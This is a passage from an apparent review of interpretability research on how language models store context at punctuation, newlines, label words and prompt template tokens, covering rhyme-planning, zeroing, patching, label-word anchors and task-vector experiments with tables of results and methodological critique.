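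Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model, though less reliably in a few that rhymed poorly without steering. Steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that attend only to the last word and the newline. In four example couplets, they replaced these heads' outputs with the ones steering would have produced, without steering at the newline itself. This reproduced 59 to 93 per cent of steering's effect on the choice of the next words.

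Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, applied probing and patching to 14 models, and the two methods gave different answers. They trained probes to predict the coming rhyme word from the state at the newline. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models, these probes did much better than probes trained on the tokens after the newline, so information about the rhyme word was present at the newline in all three families.

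The patching test used pairs of first lines with different endings, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied the newline's states in all layers from one run into the other. In Gemma-3-27B, 67 per cent of completions switched to the other rhyme. In the other 13 models, including all the Qwen3 and Llama 3 models, 0 to 7 per cent did. Copying the last word's states instead switched 76 per cent of completions in Qwen3-32B and 75 per cent in Llama-3.1-70B. Both models had the rhyme available at the newline but used the last word instead.

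Gemma-3-27B also depends on the last word at first. Around layer 30, the effect of patching shifts from the word to the newline. Ma and Rui traced this shift to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30, three of which give at least 95 per cent of the newline's attention to the rhyme word. When they altered only the information these five heads carry from the word to the newline, 57 per cent of the completions switched rhyme. Patching randomly chosen heads had no effect.

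Tokenization may help explain the difference between the families. Qwen3 and Llama 3 encode the comma and newline at the end of the line as one token, while Gemma 3 keeps them separate. But the smaller Gemma 3 models do too, and patching their newlines had almost no effect. The results for Gemma-3-27B come from only five pairs of first lines. Ma and Rui also point out that the state at the newline may affect the rhyme only when a researcher inserts it, and not in ordinary use.

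### How much context a single token holds

The rhyme studies look for one specific piece of information. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, measure how much of the earlier text they can recover from a single token, whatever that text is about. They take the token's states from every layer and combine them into one vector, *e*, with a small trained network. They then feed this vector to a copy of the model and train the copy to reconstruct all the text before the token. The score for token *i* is

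$$C_i = -\log P(w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1} \mid e_i)$$

where *w* stands for the tokens of the original text. A low score means that the copy gives the true text a high probability, so the token holds more of its context.

On fragments of Wikipedia, punctuation and determiners such as "the" had the lowest scores, and nouns had among the highest. The pattern held across several sizes of OPT, Phi and Llama models. Punctuation thus holds plenty of recoverable context, but the result for determiners complicates the storage claim, because "the" normally starts a phrase rather than closing one. Like a comma, it has little meaning of its own, which may matter more here than being at the end of a clause. The reconstruction method is also a powerful probe, since it trains a whole copy of the model. Like the newline probes in Qwen3 and Llama 3, it can find information that the model never uses.

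Razzhigaev and colleagues therefore also deleted such tokens from the prompt and measured accuracy on MMLU and BABILong. BABILong hides simple facts in long passages from books, here up to about 4,000 tokens. In one condition, they asked GPT-4o to remove only the stop words (common function words such as "the" and "and") and punctuation that did not affect the meaning. Each cell below gives the percentage accuracy on MMLU, then on BABILong.

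| Deleted tokens | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8 / 42.0 | 42.3 / 37.3 | 43.0 / 38.8 | 36.2 / 36.6 |
| Articles | 38.6 / 38.6 | 41.3 / 36.8 | 41.5 / 38.9 | 35.6 / 34.8 |
| Punctuation | 39.1 / 37.7 | 41.1 / 32.2 | 41.9 / 35.9 | 34.8 / 33.3 |
| Stop words | 34.7 / 33.4 | 35.9 / 32.4 | 36.5 / 33.1 | 33.2 / 32.6 |
| Stop words and punctuation | 34.2 / 32.2 | 35.0 / 31.4 | 35.1 / 30.7 | 32.2 / 32.2 |
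| GPT-4o's choice | 37.7 / 38.7 | 39.2 / 31.2 | 40.3 / 36.0 | 34.6 / 30.8 |

The experiment removed all punctuation, not just the commas that the abstract highlights. This lowered scores by about 1 percentage point on MMLU and 3 to 5 points on BABILong. Deleting stop words lowered them by 3 to 6.5 points on MMLU and 4 to 9 on BABILong. Deleting articles made little difference in some cases, and Llama-3-8B scored slightly higher on BABILong without them.

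Razzhigaev and colleagues conclude that models store important context in these tokens. The larger losses on BABILong fit this explanation, since stored context should be more useful in a long text. But deleting a comma also changes the text itself. It can merge two items in a list, remove the boundary between two facts or produce a kind of text that was rare in training. Any of these could lower accuracy even if the comma stored nothing. GPT-4o's deletions were meant to preserve meaning, yet on BABILong they lowered the accuracy of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B slightly more than deleting all stop words and punctuation did. If each deletion removed some stored context, deleting fewer tokens should lower accuracy less. The experiment shows that models perform better on ordinary, punctuated text but doesn't establish the reason.

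### Testing whether punctuation is necessary and sufficient

Chauhan and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the model's states instead of the text. To test necessity, they set only the states of the full stops and the question mark to zero at the output of one layer. If accuracy collapses, the marks are necessary at that layer. To test sufficiency, they kept those states and set the states of all other tokens to zero. If accuracy stays high, the marks hold everything the model needs from that layer onwards.

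The questions came from RuleTaker, a dataset of small logic problems. A typical prompt is "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?", and the possible answers are True, False and Unknown. Before fine-tuning, GPT-2 small, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and Gemma 2 2B had 27 to 45 per cent accuracy. After fine-tuning on the dataset, GPT-2 and Gemma reached 96 per cent on held-out questions and DeepSeek 93 per cent.

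| Model | Layers where the marks were sufficient | Layers where they were necessary and sufficient | Effect of patching the first full stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 7 to 11 | 5 of 12 | Peaks at layer 4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | First and last | 1 of 24 | Rises from just over 20% to about 60% at layer 4, then falls back to 20% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 12, 15 and 17 | None | Negligible |

The count for Gemma leaves out three layers in which the model could answer from the marks alone but could also answer without them.

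The GPT-2 results look different once the two marks are separated. The question mark alone was both necessary and sufficient in layer 4 and in the last five layers. But it is the final token of the example prompt, and a language model makes its prediction from the final position, so in the late layers that position would need to hold the answer even if the prompt ended in a word. The late-layer result shows that the information had reached the end of the prompt by layer 7.

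Full stops provide a better test because they come earlier. In layers 0 to 4 of GPT-2, they were necessary but not sufficient. At layer 7, keeping only the full stops preserved high accuracy, which Chauhan and colleagues take as a sign that information moves from the full stops to the question mark at that layer.

#### The dilution result

The two tests seem to contradict each other at layer 4 of GPT-2. Accuracy was high when only the question mark kept its state, so it must already have held the information the model needed. Yet accuracy was low when the researchers zeroed only the full stops, even though this left the question mark and every word intact and so kept more of the prompt than the other test did.

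Chauhan and colleagues suggest that the other tokens "dilute" the question mark. To test this, they kept the full stops at zero and the question mark intact, and restored 1 in 15, 1 in 5, half or 4 in 5 of the remaining tokens. Accuracy was high when few tokens were restored and fell as more were restored. A plausible explanation is that each restored word can draw attention weight away from the question mark and add its own content to the mixture.

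This also weakens the necessity test. GPT-2 failed at layer 4 without the full stops even though the question mark still held enough information for the answer, so the failure cannot mean that only the full stops held that information. The full stops may have kept the words from interfering, or the zeros may have disrupted the model by themselves. The results at later layers raise the same doubt, because if the question mark held enough at layer 4, it should also have been sufficient at layers 5 and 6, but it was sufficient again only from layer 7.

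#### What zeroing does to a model

In normal use, no token's whole state is zero. Zeroing a full stop's state removes any information stored there, but it also removes the signal that a full stop is present and any role the token had as an attention sink. Sun and colleagues' test on massive activations showed that losing a sink can do great damage by itself. The sufficiency test has the same weakness, because zeroing everything except the marks also zeroes the first token, which is the main sink in most models. Gemma might therefore fail the test in most layers because it has lost its sink, even if its full stops hold useful information. Replacing each state with an average, as Tigges and colleagues did with commas, would avoid much of this problem.

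Chauhan and colleagues ran both tests partly because backup components can hide the importance of whatever a researcher zeroes.

#### Moving a full stop between prompts

Their patching experiment uses only states that the model produced itself. One prompt begins "Dave is nice." and another begins "Ben is purple." The researchers copied the model's state at the first full stop of the second prompt into the same position in the first, then asked, "Is Ben purple?" The words of the first prompt don't answer this question. If the model answers as it would after reading the second prompt, the information must have come from the copied state.

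In GPT-2 and DeepSeek, patching the full stop worked best at layer 4. Patching the words of the first sentence without its full stop worked well in the earliest layers but lost much of its effect at layer 4 in both models. We would expect this pattern if information moves from the words to the full stop in the first four layers. Patching the full stop had less effect in later layers, which also makes sense, because other tokens have already drawn on its original state by then.

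For DeepSeek, patching gives stronger evidence than zeroing that punctuation stores information. Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in only one layer, but copying a single full stop at layer 4 produced the expected answer in about 60 per cent of cases, compared with about 20 per cent in the surrounding layers. The most likely reason is that the information is available both at the full stop and elsewhere. Counting only the layers where punctuation is both necessary and sufficient would miss this redundancy.

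#### Comparing the three models

Chauhan and colleagues suggest that small models with short context windows compress information early, and that punctuation gives them a place to do so. They describe GPT-2's window as the shortest, followed by DeepSeek's and then Gemma's, which would match the order of the results. But their table lists windows of about 1,000 tokens for GPT-2, 16,000 for DeepSeek and 8,000 for Gemma, so by their explanation DeepSeek should rely on punctuation least.

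The difference may also come from how the models were trained. The researchers fine-tuned all of GPT-2's weights. For the two larger models they used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of additional ones. Full fine-tuning gives a model more freedom to change how it moves information, and every RuleTaker prompt consists of short sentences that end in full stops. GPT-2 may therefore have learned to store facts at the full stops because doing so improves its performance on this dataset. Repeating the tests on a GPT-2 fine-tuned with LoRA would show how much of the difference comes from the training method.

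### How general the storage role is

Size alone does not predict which models store information at closing marks. Patching showed this storage in GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) but not in Gemma 2 2B on the same problems. On rhymes, it appeared in Gemma-3-27B but not in Gemma-3-12B or Llama-3.1-70B. All the models tested except Claude 3.5 Haiku were open, and none is among today's strongest.

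The kind of information probably matters as well. A rhyme depends on the sound of one word, and a later token can attend to that word directly. Whether a statement is true, or whether John likes parties, depends on several words together. If the model combines them once at the closing mark, later tokens do not have to combine them again. This would explain why Tigges and colleagues and Marks and Tegmark found information stored at punctuation in the main models they studied, while most models in the rhyme experiments did not rely on the newline. But the two groups of studies used different models, so testing this explanation would require giving one model both kinds of task.

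Even where punctuation and newlines store information, models usually still use the words themselves. In Pythia-2.8b, commas and words had nearly equal effects, and the two rhyme heads in Gemma 2 9B attend to both the newline and the word before it. A cache that keeps delimiters and discards older words, as SepLLM's does, would stop the model from attending to those words directly. In Llama-3.1-70B, it could remove the word that the model uses to find its rhyme. The model might then use the information at the newline, which a probe can read, but patching cannot show whether it would, because patching leaves the word in place.

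## Label words as anchors in few-shot prompts

A label word ends a worked example much as a full stop ends a clause. In the running example, "Negative" is the first position where both the first review and its answer are available. Wang and colleagues proposed that models store information at label words, which they named "anchors". Under their hypothesis, each label word gathers information from the example before it in the shallow layers, near the input, and in the deep layers this information moves from the label words to the final position, where the model uses it to choose a label.

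In the shallow layers, "Negative" would thus attend to "slow" and "dull", and "Positive" to "warm" and "funny". The vector at each label word would then represent both the label and the kind of review it goes with. In the deep layers, the last colon, which already has some information about "I loved every minute", would attend to both label words. "Positive" would match better and receive more weight, which would make it the more likely continuation. At this stage the model would no longer need the words of the two labelled reviews.

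Wang and colleagues tested this mainly on GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. They used four classification tasks: film review sentiment (SST-2), question type (TREC), news topic (AGNews) and emotion in dialogue (EmoC). Each prompt had one demonstration per class. They sampled 1,000 test inputs and averaged the results over five random seeds.

### Saliency across the layers

Saliency, which multiplies an attention weight by its gradient, gives a score *I_l(i, j)* to the connection through which position *i* gets information from position *j* in layer *l*. Wang and colleagues averaged these scores over three sets of connections:

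$$S_X = \frac{1}{|C_X|} \sum_{(i,j) \in C_X} I_l(i,j)$$

Here *p_k* is the position of the *k*-th label word and *q* is the final position.

| Average | Connections in the set | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *S_wp* | From earlier text to a label word: (*p_k*, *j*) with *j* < *p_k* | "dull" to "Negative" |
| *S_pq* | From a label word to the final position: (*q*, *p_k*) | "Positive" to the last colon |
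| *S_ww* | All others | "slow" to "dull" |

In the shallow layers, *S_wp* was high and *S_pq* was low. In deeper layers, *S_wp* declined and *S_pq* exceeded both *S_wp* and *S_ww*. Both *S_wp* and *S_pq* usually exceeded *S_ww*. The pattern was similar in all four tasks and suggested the two-stage hypothesis.

However, *S_ww* is a weak baseline. Even the short running example has several hundred connections in that set, and most of them have little to do with sentiment. A colon or a newline could also score well above the average, and this comparison would not reveal it. *S_wp* covers everything before a label word. For "Positive", this includes the whole first example and the field name "Sentiment", so a high value does not show that the label word gathers information mainly from its own review.

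### Blocking the flow into label words

To test the first stage causally, Wang and colleagues zeroed the attention weights from each label word to all earlier tokens, in either the first five or the last five layers. As a control, they did the same for randomly chosen non-label words. They ran the experiment on GPT2-XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J.

Two metrics compare the model's output with and without the block. Label loyalty measures how often the predicted label stays the same. Word loyalty takes the five most probable next words from the whole vocabulary in each case, then divides the number of words the two lists share by the number of different words across both.

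Isolating the label words in the first five layers changed the output strongly. Isolating them in the last five layers, or isolating random words, had little effect. The contrast between shallow and deep layers remained when the researchers varied the number of blocked layers.

The comparison with random words is good evidence that GPT2-XL and GPT-J depend on the information that reaches label words in the early layers. The comparison with the last five layers is weaker evidence because part of the result follows from the architecture. Isolating a label word in the final layer cannot affect the prediction, because no later layer uses the word's new vector. In the layers just before, few layers remain to carry a change to the final position.

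It is less clear what kind of information the block removes. Wang and colleagues give one AGNews example in which the model still ranked "World" above the other labels after the block, but its five most probable words changed from "World", "Technology", "Politics", "Israel" and "Human" to a newline, "The", "Google", an end-of-text marker and "A". Label loyalty is perfect in this case and word loyalty is zero. The block seems to have removed the information that a topic should come next, but not the information about which topic fits best. Isolating a label word cuts it off from both the field names and the article, so the test cannot separate these two kinds of information.

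### Attention to a label and the model's answer

For the second stage, Wang and colleagues summed the attention from the final position to each label word across all heads in a layer. They used these sums to predict the model's own answer and scored the predictions with AUC-ROC. For two labels, this is the probability that "Positive" receives more attention in a randomly chosen case where the model answers "Positive" than in one where it answers "Negative". A score of 0.5 means attention is uninformative, and 1 means it separates the cases perfectly.

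The score approached 0.8 in the deep layers of both models. To see where the link builds up, the researchers computed the share of the total excess over 0.5 that the first *l* of *N* layers account for:

$$R_l = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{l} (\mathrm{AUCROC}_i - 0.5)}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\mathrm{AUCROC}_i - 0.5)}$$

This share was negligible in the shallow layers and grew mainly in the middle and deep ones. Wang and colleagues describe it as the layers' contribution to the prediction, but it is a sum of correlations, which does not show that attention causes the prediction. The model might already favour "Positive" at the last colon because it recognises praise, and the colon might attend to the matching label word as a result.

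An additional test on LLaMA-33B makes this less likely. The researchers replaced the SST-2 labels with "A" and "B", which have no connection to sentiment, so the model had to learn from the demonstrations which letter meant positive. With eight demonstrations per class, it reached 83.0 per cent accuracy, whereas GPT2-XL and GPT-J performed close to chance with these labels. The blocking and attention analyses gave results similar to those for the smaller models. This is the paper's only test on a model above 6 billion parameters, and all its tasks were classification.

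Wang and colleagues also asked whether the label words' key vectors could explain mistakes. Two labels with similar keys should receive similar attention weights whatever the question is, so the model should confuse them. They therefore computed

$$\mathrm{Confusion}^{\mathrm{pred}}_{ij} = \frac{\|\hat{k}_{p_i} - \hat{k}_{p_j}\|}{\max_{s \neq t} \|\hat{k}_{p_s} - \hat{k}_{p_t}\|}$$

where the hat means that they kept only the ten directions in which the final position's queries vary most and scaled each by that variation. Despite its name, the score is low for pairs that the model should confuse.

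On the 500 test questions of TREC, the smallest distance between label-word keys in GPT2-XL was between "Description" and "Entity", the pair the model confused most. The measure also predicted confusion reasonably well for the other two pairs among "Description", "Entity" and "Abbreviation". The evidence is a visual comparison of two heat maps for one model and one task. The keys may be close simply because the label words have related meanings, in which case the distance would be weak evidence of what information the label words gathered from the examples.

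The paper applies the hypothesis in two methods, one that rescales attention on label words and one that replaces the demonstrations with a few stored states.

### What label words contribute

A label word such as "Positive" can help a model by showing that it is one of the possible answers, and it may also carry information about the review before it. Only the second role makes it an anchor. Stopping the final position from attending to label words removes both kinds of help.

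*Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (Cho, Inoue and colleagues, 2024) divides the process into three steps. First, the model builds a representation of each review at the token just before its label, such as the colon after "Sentiment". At the label word, it then combines this representation with the label's meaning. Finally, at the last colon, it finds the label words whose stored reviews resemble the new one and copies them. The last two steps resemble an induction circuit, in which a model predicts B after A because A was followed by B earlier in the text, except that here the match depends on meaning instead of an identical token.

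Cho and colleagues studied Llama 3 8B and 70B and Falcon 7B and 40B on six classification datasets, with four demonstrations per prompt. To find which token best represents the text, they tested whether each token's hidden states place the same texts close together as a sentence-embedding model does. In Llama 3 70B, the token before the label did best, and the label word did noticeably worse. They present this as an important supplement to Wang and colleagues' work, which concentrated on label words.

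They then cut the attention connections behind each step in Llama 3 8B, which was 68.55 per cent accurate when intact. The figures below are changes in percentage points.

| Connections cut | First quarter of layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration text to the token before its label | −5.0 | −30.6 |
| Question text to the final position | −13.9 | −28.4 |
| Token before a label to the label word | −2.2 | −3.4 |
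| Label words to the final position | −5.1 | −10.2 |

Cutting the same number of random connections lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 points in these conditions. Removing all the demonstrations lowered it by 17.9 points, so label words provide much, but not all, of the demonstrations' benefit. Cho and colleagues suggest that the final position also takes information directly from the corresponding tokens in earlier examples. Cutting the connections among those tokens in every layer lowered accuracy by 1.56 points.

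In the first row of the table, cutting demonstration text from the token before its label did more harm than leaving the demonstrations out. The damaged states must have misled the model, so the loss does not measure how much useful information they held. The small loss in the third row means that either stored text matters little at label words in this model, or the label words get it directly from the review.

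### Separating the label from its example

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) describes experiments that separate the two contributions in Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. The prompts had two classes and up to twelve demonstrations. Most of the labels were arbitrary, such as "foo" and "bar", so their meaning could not reveal the answer. The researchers measured the margin in nats, as the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. A margin of 2 nats makes the correct label about seven times as likely as the other.

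They first swapped the two labels throughout a prompt, which reverses the correct answer. In Qwen3-4B, patching only the label words' value vectors in layers 21 to 29 reproduced 86 per cent of the effect. Next, they kept the labels and replaced one demonstration's sentence with a sentence of the other class. This moved the margin by 2.87 nats, and patching only the label words' keys in the same layers reproduced 2.35 nats of that change. Replacing the sentence with another of the same class and length moved the margin by only 0.08 nats.

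The value thus holds the label, while the key holds the class of the sentence before the label. In the running example, the last colon would attend more to "Positive" because that token's key represents a favourable review, and the token's value would then supply the word "Positive". A token can therefore be an anchor even if its value is the same in every text, because earlier text can change its key and so change how much attention it receives. Someone who checked only the value vector would miss this.

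About twenty attention heads in the middle layers write the class into the label word. They attend from the label word directly to the words of its own sentence, which is consistent with the small loss Cho and colleagues saw when they cut off only the token in between. No single head is essential. In Qwen3-4B, about ninety heads in the upper layers then read the label words from the final position. Patching the outputs of twenty of these heads reproduced about 60 per cent of the effect of changing the class. Patching twenty such headsSmolLM3-3B reproduced all of the effect, and the share in Llama-3.2-3B was about half. These results provide causal evidence for the second stage described by Wang and colleagues, whose attention scores could not provide it.

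The readers also favour recent examples. About two dozen other heads in Qwen3-4B counteract this by lowering the score of the last label in the prompt. When Gao and Gao disabled these heads, the average margin rose by 1.39 nats, but the model tended to repeat that label.

The layers do not fully match the two-stage hypothesis. In Llama-3.2-3B, patching the label words' keys and values in the first 7 of 28 layers reproduced almost none of the effect of changing a sentence. Wang and colleagues found that blocking had the strongest effect in the first five layers of their models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. Those models may gather class information earlier, or early blocking may mostly remove the signal that the label word is an answer in a list of examples, as in the AGNews case.

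Other researchers look for a task vector, a compact description of the whole task that a few attention heads deliver to the final position. Gao and Gao cite Zheng and colleagues (2024) and Hu and colleagues (2025) for the idea that label words carry task information locally. In Gao and Gao's account, each label word stores one pairing of a class with a label. No label word needs to hold the rule that praise is "foo" and complaints are "bar", because the model can apply it by comparing the new sentence with the stored pairings. That may be enough for two classes, but Gao and Gao didn't test whether it is enough for instructions or tasks with long answers.

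### When a model does not read the label words

The reader heads work reliably only if some label has appeared more than once. In Gao and Gao's experiments with arbitrary labels, the model retrieved the right label about 20 per cent of the time with one demonstration per class, 60 to 80 per cent with two and 96 per cent with six. Heads in the early layers detect a repeated label, and other heads pass this signal to the final position, where it makes the reader heads attend less to the first token.

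On prompts with four different labels, one attention head in layer 29 of Qwen3-4B gave 0.91 of its attention to the attention sink and copied nothing. When two labels each appeared twice, the sink's share fell to 0.21. The same head can therefore be idle on one prompt, as the no-op account describes, and use label words as anchors on another.

Gao and Gao suggest that a model needs such a gate because most text contains no demonstrations, so copying a label after every arrow would usually be a mistake. They trained small transformers to test this. When copying an unrepeated label always worked in training, no gate appeared. When repetition was the only sign that copying would work, four of five training runs learned the task, and a gate appeared in all four.

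The gate's strength differs between models. When no label was repeated in the prompt, Llama-3.2-3B still produced a label 67 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for Qwen3-4B. The running example and Wang and colleagues' main prompts also have no repeated label. But Wang and colleagues got similar results with two demonstrations per class, which suggests that repetition matters less in GPT2-XL and GPT-J or with labels that have their own meaning.

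### Why wrong labels may do little harm

In 2022, Min and colleagues reported that giving demonstrations random labels often reduces a model's accuracy only slightly. This seems to conflict with the anchor account. If "Positive" follows "The plot is slow and dull", the label's key should represent an unfavourable review. Another unfavourable review would then match that key, and the last colon would copy the wrong label.

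One answer is that demonstrations have more than one use. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue distinguish task recognition (learning what the possible labels are) from task learning (learning how inputs map to labels). Random labels disrupt the mapping but leave the set of labels intact. A model that already understands sentiment may only need to see that the answer should be "Positive" or "Negative".

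Cho and colleagues offer a second explanation, that the label word partly corrects the error. They found that almost the same number of heads pass text information to the label word whether the label is correct or wrong, so a wrong label does not stop the transfer. They also trained a simple classifier on states at the token before the label and applied it to the label words. It identified the text's class better there than at the preceding token if the label was correct, and worse if it was wrong. They infer that the text and the label's own meaning share some directions in the vector, so they reinforce each other when they agree and partly cancel when they conflict. An unfavourable review labelled "Positive" would leave a mixed state, which a later unfavourable review would match less well.

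Neither explanation would apply to labels such as "foo" and "bar", because they have no meaning that the model could use to correct the pairing or answer from prior knowledge. Random pairings should therefore reduce accuracy to chance.

Gao and Gao measured how much of the margin depends on the demonstrations and how much on the meaning of the label words. They ran the same prompts with natural labels, such as "animal" and "food" for the topic of a sentence, and with those labels swapped. Half the sum of the two margins is the part due to the demonstrations, and half the difference is the part due to the words' meaning. For Qwen3-4B, these are (5.40 + 0.35) / 2 = 2.87 and (5.40 − 0.35) / 2 = 2.52 nats, after rounding.

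| Qwen3 base model | Margin, natural labels | Margin, exchanged labels | Part from demonstrations | Part from word meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7B | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 4B | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8B | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

The part of the margin that comes from word meaning lies mostly outside the heads that write and read label words. If random labels made the demonstrations' part cancel out on average, Qwen3-4B would still have a margin of about 2.5 nats, which makes the correct label about twelve times as likely as the other. Accuracy depends only on which label ranks first, so it could stay high even if the margin fell by half. This is an extrapolation from Gao and Gao's figures, since they swapped all the labels and did not test random ones. It reconciles the two findings because a model can use label words as anchors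 and still answer correctly when the pairings of inputs and labels are uninformative.

It also predicts more harm from wrong labels in larger models, because the demonstrations' part grows faster with model size than the other part. Wei and colleagues reported in 2023 that large models follow swapped labels more than small ones do. Cho and colleagues suggest that larger models have longer vectors, in which text and label meaning overlap less, but they did not measure this overlap across sizes. Gao and Gao's explanation has more evidence. They found that the heads that suppress word meaning had a combined effect of 1.7 nats in the 0.6B model and 4.0 nats in the 8B model.

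Instruction tuning does not remove the balance between demonstrations and word meaning. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, demonstrations contributed 7.30 nats and word meaning 6.75, both about 2.5 times as much as in the base model. Gao and Gao kept 189 heads that they had identified in the base model and replaced the output of all other heads at the final position with output from another prompt. This preserved 79 per cent of the contribution from demonstrations.

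## Colons, arrows and field names that signal the task

The label words in a few-shot prompt can change from one example to the next, but the template tokens repeat unchanged. Here the template tokens of the running example are between guillemets, with ↵ for a newline:

```
«Review:» The plot is slow and dull.«↵»
«Sentiment:» Negative«↵»
«Review:» A warm, funny film.«↵»
«Sentiment:» Positive«↵»
«Review:» I loved every minute.«↵»
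«Sentiment:»
```

The model has to produce the answer at the last template token, a colon. The two earlier colons after "Sentiment" are similar, because the model computes a prediction at every token and the right prediction there is also a label word. These colons could represent both the review before them, as Cho and colleagues found, and the task of judging it in one word.

The model has to bring information from the demonstrations to the last token, whatever that token is. But this does not mean that the model uses the earlier template tokens, or that the last token represents the task separately from the review.

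### Hiding template tokens from the question

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models*, divided the tokens in each demonstration, except the label words, into three groups. Template tokens are the field names, colons and newlines. Stopword tokens are punctuation marks and common words, such as "the" and "of", that also appear in the instruction at the start of the prompt. Content tokens are the rest of the input text. Their film review prompts had the same field names as the running example. In that example, the full stops would be stopword tokens, but the comma in "A warm, funny film" would be a content token, because their film review instruction contains no comma. They reached the same conclusions with a longer, standard list of stopwords.

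The model first processed all the demonstrations normally, so their tokens could exchange information. The researchers then stopped every token of the question, not just the last colon, from attending to one or two of the groups. The instruction and the label words stayed visible. They called a group performance-critical if accuracy was much higher with that group than with no demonstrations, and much lower without it than with the full prompt. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on six classification datasets, with four demonstrations per prompt.

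| Demonstration tokens visible to the question | OpenLlama 3B | Mistral 7B | Llama 33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 58.0 | 80.2 | 81.6 |
| Template and stopword | 57.1 | 79.6 | 80.1 |
| Template | 56.9 | 79.2 | 79.2 |
| Stopword | 53.2 | 77.9 | 72.3 |
| Content and stopword | 34.3 | 57.3 | 48.9 |
| Content | 34.3 | 49.5 | 47.9 |
| No demonstrations | 19.5 | 59.5 | 54.6 |

Content tokens far outnumber the others, yet hiding all of them cost these models at most 1.5 points.

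With only content tokens visible, Llama 2 7B scored 0.9 per cent on AGNews, which has four topics. Guessing would give about 25 per cent, so the model must usually have produced something other than a topic, and the low score does not mean that it misjudged the text. Wang and colleagues saw the same kind of failure in an AGNews example when they isolated the label words. Template tokens therefore help at least partly by signalling that a label comes next.

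The scores for content and stopword tokens should be treated with caution, because they are much lower than those for stopword tokens alone. Bai and colleagues counted the newline as both a template and a stopword token, and hid it when they hid either group. Accuracy was much higher when they left it visible. An appendix that repeats the test on more questions also gives much higher scores with template tokens hidden. OpenLlama 3B scored 57.3 per cent on DBPedia there and 7.4 per cent in the main results, although they describe the two sets of results as nearly identical. If the newline explains this gap, much of the apparent effect of field names and colons came from hiding newlines.

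Gemma 3 4B, the newest model tested, depended less on the template. Across three datasets, it averaged 81.4 per cent with template tokens hidden and 85.6 per cent with content tokens hidden.

To test whether the other tokens had gathered information from the content, the researchers deleted the content tokens instead of hiding them. Llama 33B averaged 70.4 per cent accuracy after deletion and 80.1 per cent after hiding. Across four models, the gap ranged from 5.5 to 17.9 percentage points. This suggests that template and stopword tokens act as anchors for the content. But as in Razzhigaev and colleagues' experiment, deletion also changes the text, which could lower accuracy by itself.

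In a large enough model, template tokens also help without the label words. On RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, Llama 33B scored 79.0 per cent when the question could attend to both template tokens and label words, and 71.8 per cent when it could attend only to template tokens. Llama 7B scored 66.3 per cent with both and 40.7 per cent with template tokens alone, which is below the roughly 50 per cent expected from guessing.

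### Meaning, repetition and structure

Bai and colleagues name three properties that make a token performance-critical: a meaning related to the task, repetition through the prompt, and a role in separating the parts of an example. To test the first two, they changed the field names but kept the colons and newlines. One version exchanged the two names, so that "Answer:" came before each news article and "Article:" before its topic. Another replaced them with random strings, such as "dsafjkldafdsajk:", which were either the same in every example or different each time. These are average accuracies in per cent on the same six datasets:

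| Field names | OpenLlama 3B | Llama 7B | Llama 13B | Llama 33B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.0 | 74.8 | 70.4 | 81.6 |
| Exchanged | 57.8 | 49.8 | 63.7 | 73.2 |
| Same random strings in every example | 52.6 | 15.5 | 49.3 | 68.2 |
| Different random strings in each example | 38.8 | 11.6 | 24.3 | 64.2 |

A correctly placed colon is therefore not enough. When the field names were swapped in film-review prompts, Llama 7B's score fell from 94.3 to 11.4 per cent, far below the 50 per cent expected by chance with two classes. The model probably started writing a review because the prompt now ended in "Review:". Repeating the same strings also matters, since every model did worse when they varied. The size of the effect doesn't follow model size, though. Llama 7B did much worse than the smaller OpenLlama 3B with any random strings.

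The evidence for the third property is weaker. With a single demonstration, which rules out repetition between examples, Llama 33B scored 85.3 per cent on AGNews with the original field names and 69.7 per cent with random ones. Without template tokens, every model scored zero. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the loss of structure. But in a related test with four demonstrations, removing the template also reduced accuracy to zero, and restoring only the last token of the prompt brought it back to its original level. The models could evidently separate the demonstrations well enough, but needed a cue at the end to produce a label.

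### Task vectors

The experiments above leave the demonstrations in the prompt. A stronger test is to remove them and keep only the state at the last template token. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, did this with prompts in which an arrow separates each input from its output:

1. They ran the model on demonstrations followed by an unrelated query, such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →".
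2. They saved the state at the last arrow after a middle layer *L*.
3. They started a new run on "Corn →", without demonstrations.
4. At layer *L*, they replaced the arrow's state with the saved one and let the remaining layers finish the computation.

If the saved state represents the task of naming a colour, the model should answer "Yellow". "Plum" stands in for "Corn" in the first run so that the saved state cannot contain the answer to the real question. In symbols, the claim is that

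$$T([S, x]) \approx f(x;\, \theta), \qquad \theta = \mathcal{A}(S)$$

where *T* is the full model, *S* the demonstrations and *x* the query. The first *L* layers, *A*, compress the demonstrations into the task vector *θ*, and the later layers, *f*, apply it to the query.

Hendel and colleagues tested 18 simple tasks with one-token answers on LLaMA 7B, 13B and 30B, GPT-J and three Pythia models. With a task vector in place of demonstrations, the models kept about 80 to 90 per cent of their normal few-shot accuracy, whereas they reached only 10 to 20 per cent with neither.

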